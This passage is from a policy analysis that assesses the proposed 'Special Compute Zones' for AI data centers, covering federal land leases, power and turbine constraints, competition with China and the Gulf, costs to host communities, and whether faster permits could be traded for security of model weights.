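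Trump's approach to NEPA may also discourage conditions. Federal aid does not need NEPA review when the agency has little control over how the recipient uses it. If a loan lets officials approve a cluster's design, screen its staff and stop payments after a failed security test, the agency has more control and opponents have a better argument that NEPA applies. The government could reduce this problem by writing general security standards instead of supervising each project. Even so, a loan with few conditions is now the easiest to defend in court, although the Institute wanted extensive conditions.

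Federal policy offered companies land, faster permits and possible financing, as the proposal recommended, but dropped what companies were supposed to give in return.

### Federal land in practice

Leases could still bring back some of the conditions. Trump's order neither requires nor forbids the Energy Department to protect model weights on its land. As the landlord, the department could write security rules into a lease and evict a tenant that breaks them. Whether the exchange survives on federal land therefore depends more on the terms of each lease than on the two orders.

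The department listed 16 possible sites in April 2025, while Biden's order was in force. Its search continued after the order ended, and in July it chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

Paducah is the furthest along toward a large project. The government once enriched uranium there for weapons and power plants, and is still cleaning up the contamination. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose the investment firm Brookfield Asset Management to develop and operate a data center complex costing about $100 billion, according to an Associated Press story, *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026). The complex would have its own gas plant and batteries. The department estimates in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*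 (2026) that it will create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones.

The Paducah site resembles what Fist and Datta had in mind, federal land with a nuclear past where a company generates its own power, but it is much smaller. *US To Build $100 Billion AI Data Centre* (Pandey, 2026) puts the campus at 1.8 GW, a little over a third of the 5 GW minimum for a zone. At the same cost per gigawatt, a 5 GW zone would cost about $280 billion. Paducah's developers expect to finish in 2031, four years after Biden's target for full operation. Biden's rule would also have required them to capture the gas plant's carbon dioxide or secure enough clean power from elsewhere.

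Progress at the other sites has been uneven. At Savannah River, the department chose the engineering company Amentum for lease talks on a project with 2 GW of on-site power. It turned down the proposals for Oak Ridge for the time being. In March 2026 it announced a project similar to the one at Paducah at another former enrichment plant, in Portsmouth, Ohio, which was not one of the original four sites. These projects suggest real demand for federal land, but leasing is slow even when the government is willing. Biden's order set a first deadline of June 2025 for choosing winners, and Amentum still had to negotiate a lease after it was selected.

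The Interior Department, which manages far more land than the Energy Department, began its own effort in 2026 to place data centers on public land. The permitting bill that the Senate took up in November 2026 would help these projects, and the power lines and pipelines that serve them, more than it would help data centers on private land, which often need no NEPA review.

### How much of this came from the Institute

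On March 15, 2025, the Institute for Progress (2025) responded to the White House's request for ideas for the Action Plan. Its submission put Special Compute Zones first and listed the same five steps as its full plan. The submission allows the government to reuse its contents "without attribution", so the absence of a credit in the Action Plan doesn't show whether the government used them.

Both the Institute's submission and Trump's order include federal sites and shared NEPA exclusions, but Biden had ordered both before the full plan came out. Trump's order has none of the ideas that set the zones apart: the 5 GW minimum, the use of the Defense Production Act and the requirement that companies improve security in return for government help. Neither that order nor the infrastructure part of the Action Plan uses the term "Special Compute Zones". Trump did drop the clean-power rule, as the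 Institute had asked, but he supported coal and gas and had reason to do so without the Institute's advice.

The Institute's influence on Biden's order is also doubtful. The White House was already working on the problem when the Institute's paper came out on October 23, 2024, less than three months before the order. It had met with AI and energy companies that September, and it announced a task force on AI data centers on October 29. The paper described an exchange similar to the one in the order, and officials may have read it.

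AI companies were making similar requests. PYMNTS's *An OpenAI Push for ‘Digital Enterprise Zones’ May Supercharge US AI Development* describes OpenAI's plan for states and the federal government to create AI economic zones together. The plan became public in November 2024, within weeks of the Institute's first sketch. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that the country should build 50 GW of new power for AI by 2027 and speed up permits. Because several groups were asking for power and permits, a match between the Institute's proposal and federal policy on either subject is weak evidence that the Institute influenced the policy.

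Other parts of the Action Plan match the Institute's proposals more closely. The Institute's submission suggested a large defense-led program on interpretability, the study of how AI models reach their answers, and the Action Plan proposes one under the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The submission also proposed a pilot data center with very strong security, and the Action Plan calls for high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. These overlaps make it more plausible that the Institute influenced policy on research and government security than on the zones, but they do not prove that officials borrowed from it, because other organizations supported similar work.

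The Institute kept promoting the zones through a wider coalition. In 2025 it published Fist's shorter version of the proposal in *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook*, a collection produced with the Foundation for American Innovation, American Compass and the New American Industrial Alliance Foundation. The collection gave the idea a way to reach conservative policymakers, although the government had not adopted its central bargain. Advocates in Europe borrowed the term for their own proposals.

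## The objections, and what the buildout to the end of 2026 shows

American companies reached gigawatt scale without any zones. Their buildout is the best test so far of the forecasts behind the proposal, and it supports those who doubt that the country needs the zones. Della Rocca and Schneider criticized the Institute's plan directly in the ChinaTalk interview. The other critics discussed below write about AI power, competition with China or data centers in general, so their arguments apply to the zones only indirectly.

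### Whether electricity is the limit

In a December 2025 article, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* collects the article with several others.

Price is one reason to agree with them. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), models the finances of a 100-megawatt data center. Doubling electricity prices would reduce an American site's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion by $441 million, while opening a year late would reduce it by $543 million. The owner can therefore pay for whichever source of power is available soonest.

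Power supply can also grow fast where the market allows it. On the main Texas grid, peak solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Average solar output is far lower, but this growth came from one source of power in one state.

The existing grid has spare capacity too, because utilities build it to meet demand in the few busiest hours. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* cites an estimate by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University that the grid could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut back for 0.25% of the year, or about 22 hours. By the Institute's figures, leaving an H100 idle for that long wastes about $28 of its capital cost, a small loss in exchange for an earlier connection.

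CSIS, by contrast, treats electricity as the tightest constraint on American computing. Anthropic forecast in July 2025 that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028, and called meeting that need a significant challenge. Even Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes power as "a key constraint". Much of the dispute is about whether a power shortage would stop the buildout or only make it slower and more expensive.

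The choice of remedy matters more for the zones. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) narrows 66 barriers to new power down to the 17 that the federal government could help remove by 2030, then estimates how much capacity each group of reforms could free.

| Reforms | Examples | Capacity by 2030 | Place in the Institute's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | Federal land, shared environmental reviews | 16–54 GW | Central |
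| Grid connections | Reusing existing connections, clearer rules | 65–130 GW | Reuse of old coal and nuclear sites |
| Transmission | Getting more out of existing lines | 0–7 GW or more | Not one of its five parts |
| Backup and on-site power | Cleaner backup generators, new tariffs | 11–106 GW | On-site power plants |
| All together | | 92–297 GW | |

Permits account for less than a fifth of the total at either end of the range. RAND also warns that faster permits will have limited benefit while the queue for grid connections remains long. A zone with its own power plants avoids that queue, so the warning applies more to Trump's order than to the Institute's plan. But the largest gains come from changing the rules of the ordinary grid, which would help every builder without requiring a zone.

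The Institute can accept all this and still support the zones, because delay is expensive. If Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figure scales with cluster size, a 5 GW cluster that opened a year late would lose about $27 billion in value.

### The largest clusters and the 5 GW forecast

IFP predicted in October 2024 that staying at the forefront of AI would probably require 5 GW clusters by late 2029. By November 2026 the largest site was about a quarter of that size. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, could supply about 1,037 MW to its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had 946 MW at Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and OpenAI had 824 MW at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Cooling and other overhead typically add 20 to 40%, which brings the total for each of the two largest sites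 to between 1.2 and 1.3 GW.

The record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace some site would reach 5 GW in the middle of 2028, but the projects under way are slower. The largest is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach 2.263 GW in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW with overhead. That would mean the record was doubling roughly every 16 months, and at that rate it would pass 5 GW in the second half of 2029. Epoch AI leaves out projects that have not broken ground, so a bigger one may still appear. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a 5 GW supercomputer for as early as 2028, which now looks at least a year too early, but the Institute's own date is still possible.

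An independent forecast also comes close to the Institute's. EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, produced *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) with Epoch AI. It forecasts that a single leading training run could need more than 4 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*.

The million-chip part of the Institute's forecast should come true first. In December 2025 the Abilene site was running about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts, or about 2 kilowatts each. A million of them would need just over 2 gigawatts before overhead, about the planned capacity of the Wisconsin campus.

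According to Epoch AI, computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months, faster than its power has grown. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, well short of the fivefold growth in training compute that the Institute started from. Longer runs and more efficient training can fill part of the gap, and developers could also train one model across several sites. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, or about 0.8 GW per site, roughly what Abilene has now. It expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first, but if training across such distances works well, there is much less reason to insist on 5 GW in one region.

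Worldwide demand has probably grown faster than the low forecasts predicted. Epoch AI put the power capacity of all AI data centers at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. The Institute started from 10 GW in 2024, so the industry may already have added the 20 GW that Goldman Sachs expected by 2030. These totals are rough. Only months earlier, EPRI and Epoch AI had estimated American AI capacity at around 5 GW, which is hard to reconcile with a world total of 30 GW when most large clusters are in the United States.

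### Gas turbines without a zone

SpaceXAI got power for Colossus 2 without federal help by putting gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval there sooner, according to Epoch AI (2026). Other companies plan to do the same on a larger scale. *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (Uptime Intelligence, 2026) reports that the biggest proposals of 2025 were for multi-gigawatt campuses with their own off-grid power plants. Companies are adopting the on-site generation that the Institute recommended, but without the security conditions it proposed.

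Equipment shortages may stop them from going much further. GE Vernova's backlog of gas turbines reached 100 GW by June 2026, and prices for new units rose 10 to 20%, according to The Power Bill (2026), an energy newsletter. Buyers of large transformers in North America wait more than two years on average, and sometimes five. On-site power does not avoid these shortages. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* finds weak points in the supply of electrical equipment for off-grid projects as well.

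This part of the original argument has held up best. Even if turbine prices doubled, the data center in the Carnegie model would lose only $168 million, less than a third of the cost of a year's delay. Builders will therefore pay far more for a turbine, but once the factories are full, higher offers mostly determine which buyers get one. A priority order under the Defense Production Act would let the government decide instead. Putting one 5 GW zone ahead of a 100 GW queue would delay everyone else modestly, but ten zones would put 50 GW ahead, half as much capacity as the whole backlog.

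### Whether the race with China justifies the hurry

Some critics reject the idea that the United States must hurry to stay ahead of China. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that whoever builds sufficiently advanced AI first will gain a lasting advantage. It argues that AI has no finish line and that rivals will copy each advance, and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

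Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military dominance when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. Bauschard also asks why, if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, we should assume that the United States would still control it.

Defenders of a lead in AI can make a more modest case. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries that host the clusters will influence who controls AI and how people use it, and that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures that cause accidents. They want democracies to have a larger share of the buildout, not a faster buildout overall. Their argument doesn't depend on the AI race having an end point, and neither do the Institute's reasons for building at home, which were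 economic value, supervision and protection from theft.

The evidence on China is less favorable to the Institute's case, which cited China's 50 GW a year of new generating capacity as a warning. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, still expect China's electricity boom to help it narrow the gap. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, also put China ahead in energy but consider the United States and its allies dominant in chips and cloud computing.

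Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, suggests that chips matter more than electricity at present. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images of the site's cooling equipment that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing hardware, 30% of the figure for Colossus 2. One building was not yet running, and the other three had about as much computing capacity as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, 7% of the total at Colossus 2. SpaceXAI gets three to four times as much computation per megawatt. Horinger had still used about 11% of all the Ascend 910C chips, Huawei's main AI chip, that were available by August 2026. Nine more sites like it would have exhausted the supply, however much electricity China had.

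Estimates of the overall chip gap vary widely. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total output of computing capacity at about a 25th of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* implies a much larger gap, arguing that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. On either estimate, export controls on chips do more to preserve the American lead than faster power plants would. That could change if the controls were loosened, because China's spare electricity would then be very useful. The Council calculates that importing three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

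The US lead over China in AI models is small compared with its lead in computing capacity. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimates that US models are six to nine months ahead, with about seven times as much computing capacity. Goujon and colleagues rate the two countries' models as equal. Since seven times the capacity has produced less than a year's lead, it is doubtful that somewhat faster construction would produce a lasting one.

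### Building in the Gulf

The Institute also feared that clusters would go to the Gulf. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and the European Union had less than 5% of the capacity. But projects are completed slightly faster in the United Arab Emirates, where a typical one takes about 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 months in favorable parts of the United States, such as Texas, and 42 in Germany.

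The Carnegie model ranks the Emirates first among ten countries and the United States second, with a data center worth about 3.5% more in the Emirates. The United States would rank first if its projects took nine months less, but fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada, if they took a year longer. This supports the Institute's case for speed, though the model covers a 100-megawatt site, a fiftieth the size of a zone.

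American companies are already involved in large projects in the Gulf. OpenAI is to use Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 owns. In mid-2026 Epoch AI projected that the campus would have computing capacity equivalent to 250,000 H100s by December and 2 million by January 2028. The 2028 figure would be almost twice Colossus 2's current capacity, but only a little over half of what Meta plans for its Hyperion campus by the same month. An arrangement like this lets American companies keep some of the profit but gives up much of the supervision and legal protection that the Institute wanted.

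War has since made the Gulf less attractive. Iran's military publicly threatened Stargate UAE, and one estimate put the price of war insurance at $5 million per $100 million of coverage, a nineteenfold rise. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a data center in the Emirates would be worth 1.7% less than one in the United States if the war is short and 7.8% less if it is long. They assume that insurance costs only 1% of capital cost a year even in a long war, so the gap may be larger. The conflict strengthens the argument for building in the United States, but it also means the country may already be the best location without any new program.

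### What host communities pay

Data centers used about 4.5% of US electricity in mid-2026. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that they could use 9.5 to 15% by 2030 (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*).

Extra demand does not always raise other customers' bills. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) at Columbia University says a new customer can lower the average cost of power where the grid has spare capacity, because more users share the fixed costs. Bills can rise where power is scarce or the utility must build a lot, and the result also depends on how regulators divide the costs. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants data centers to pay their fair share and wants public money to go to states that freeze or cut household rates for four years.

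In March 2026 seven large technology companies joined the White House in a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, according to the blog Climateer Invest (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Don't risk the AI revolution over electricity populism* argues that the companies can and will pay for the power infrastructure they need. But the pledge is 485 words long, and state regulators, who set most retail rates, will have to work out the details.

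A zone that generates its own power keeps most of these costs off the local grid. It could still raise bills elsewhere if its priority order delayed a utility's new turbine and the utility had to run older, more expensive plants in the meantime. The households that pay might live several states away and have no say in the zone.

Tax breaks are easier to criticize. Typical state incentives are worth $338 million over the life of the Carnegie model's 100-megawatt site, or about $17 billion if scaled to 5 GW. A year's delay costs the owner far more than the incentives are worth, so a state that can offer quick power has little need to give up the revenue. The $100 billion Paducah complex is expected to have only about 600 permanent jobs, though the Washington Examiner piece lists jobs among the local benefits.

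Gas turbines also produce nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and many cooling systems evaporate large amounts of water. Concerns about these effects, bills and the loss of local control can lead governments to pause construction. By 2026 developers' allies had a legal argument against these moratoria. Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46* lists a Heatmap story about lawsuits challenging them as unconstitutional.

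Building on federal land avoids some of this opposition because local governments have less control there. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) ranks two federal nuclear weapons sites, Pantex in Texas and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri, among the most promising data center sites it studied. But exhaust, water use and demand for gas still affect the surrounding area, and counties cannot tax the land itself, though some states tax a private tenant's buildings. Neighbors could therefore bear many of the same burdens with less power to refuse a project or bargain for something in return. They could still sue, and Fist and Datta's untested ways around environmental review would give them more grounds to do so.

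### Whether the security exchange would work

The exchange may be unnecessary if companies improve security without it. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security, though no zone or permit required it to. The delay is evidence against the Institute's claim that competition keeps companies from spending enough on protection, but only for one company. It also suggests that a leading developer did not consider its security good enough for its next model, and its competitors have no obligation to wait.

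China's shortage of chips makes stealing a model more tempting. Running a model takes so few chips that even Horinger could run many copies of a stolen one. One successful theft could erase a lead of six to nine months. Security conditions could therefore be worth having even if the United States has all the power it needs.

Companies now share data centers, which makes those conditions harder to write. Amazon owns the New Carlisle campus, Oracle owns the Abilene site, and SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, which Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of at least six large sites with three different owners. If one of those sites were a zone with excellent security, a thief could try another that held the same weights. The conditions would have to cover the developer and every place it keeps a model, as well as the owner of the building in the zone. Fist's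 narrower goal of protecting new models before their release is easier to meet, because a developer can keep an unreleased model in fewer places.

Faster approval would give the government something valuable to trade. On Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures, a six-month delay would cost a 5 GW cluster almost $18 billion, about three times the capital cost of a million idle H100s. They too recommend fast-track reviews for data centers that meet certain conditions, and say that governments can ask for a lot as long as they really do shorten approval times. Their examples are clean energy, grid investment and tax commitments, but a government could also ask for security measures.

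Companies in Texas can already get land and permits quickly, so a zone there would have to offer something else. Earlier turbine delivery may be the best option, since the federal government can order it and companies often cannot buy it at any price.
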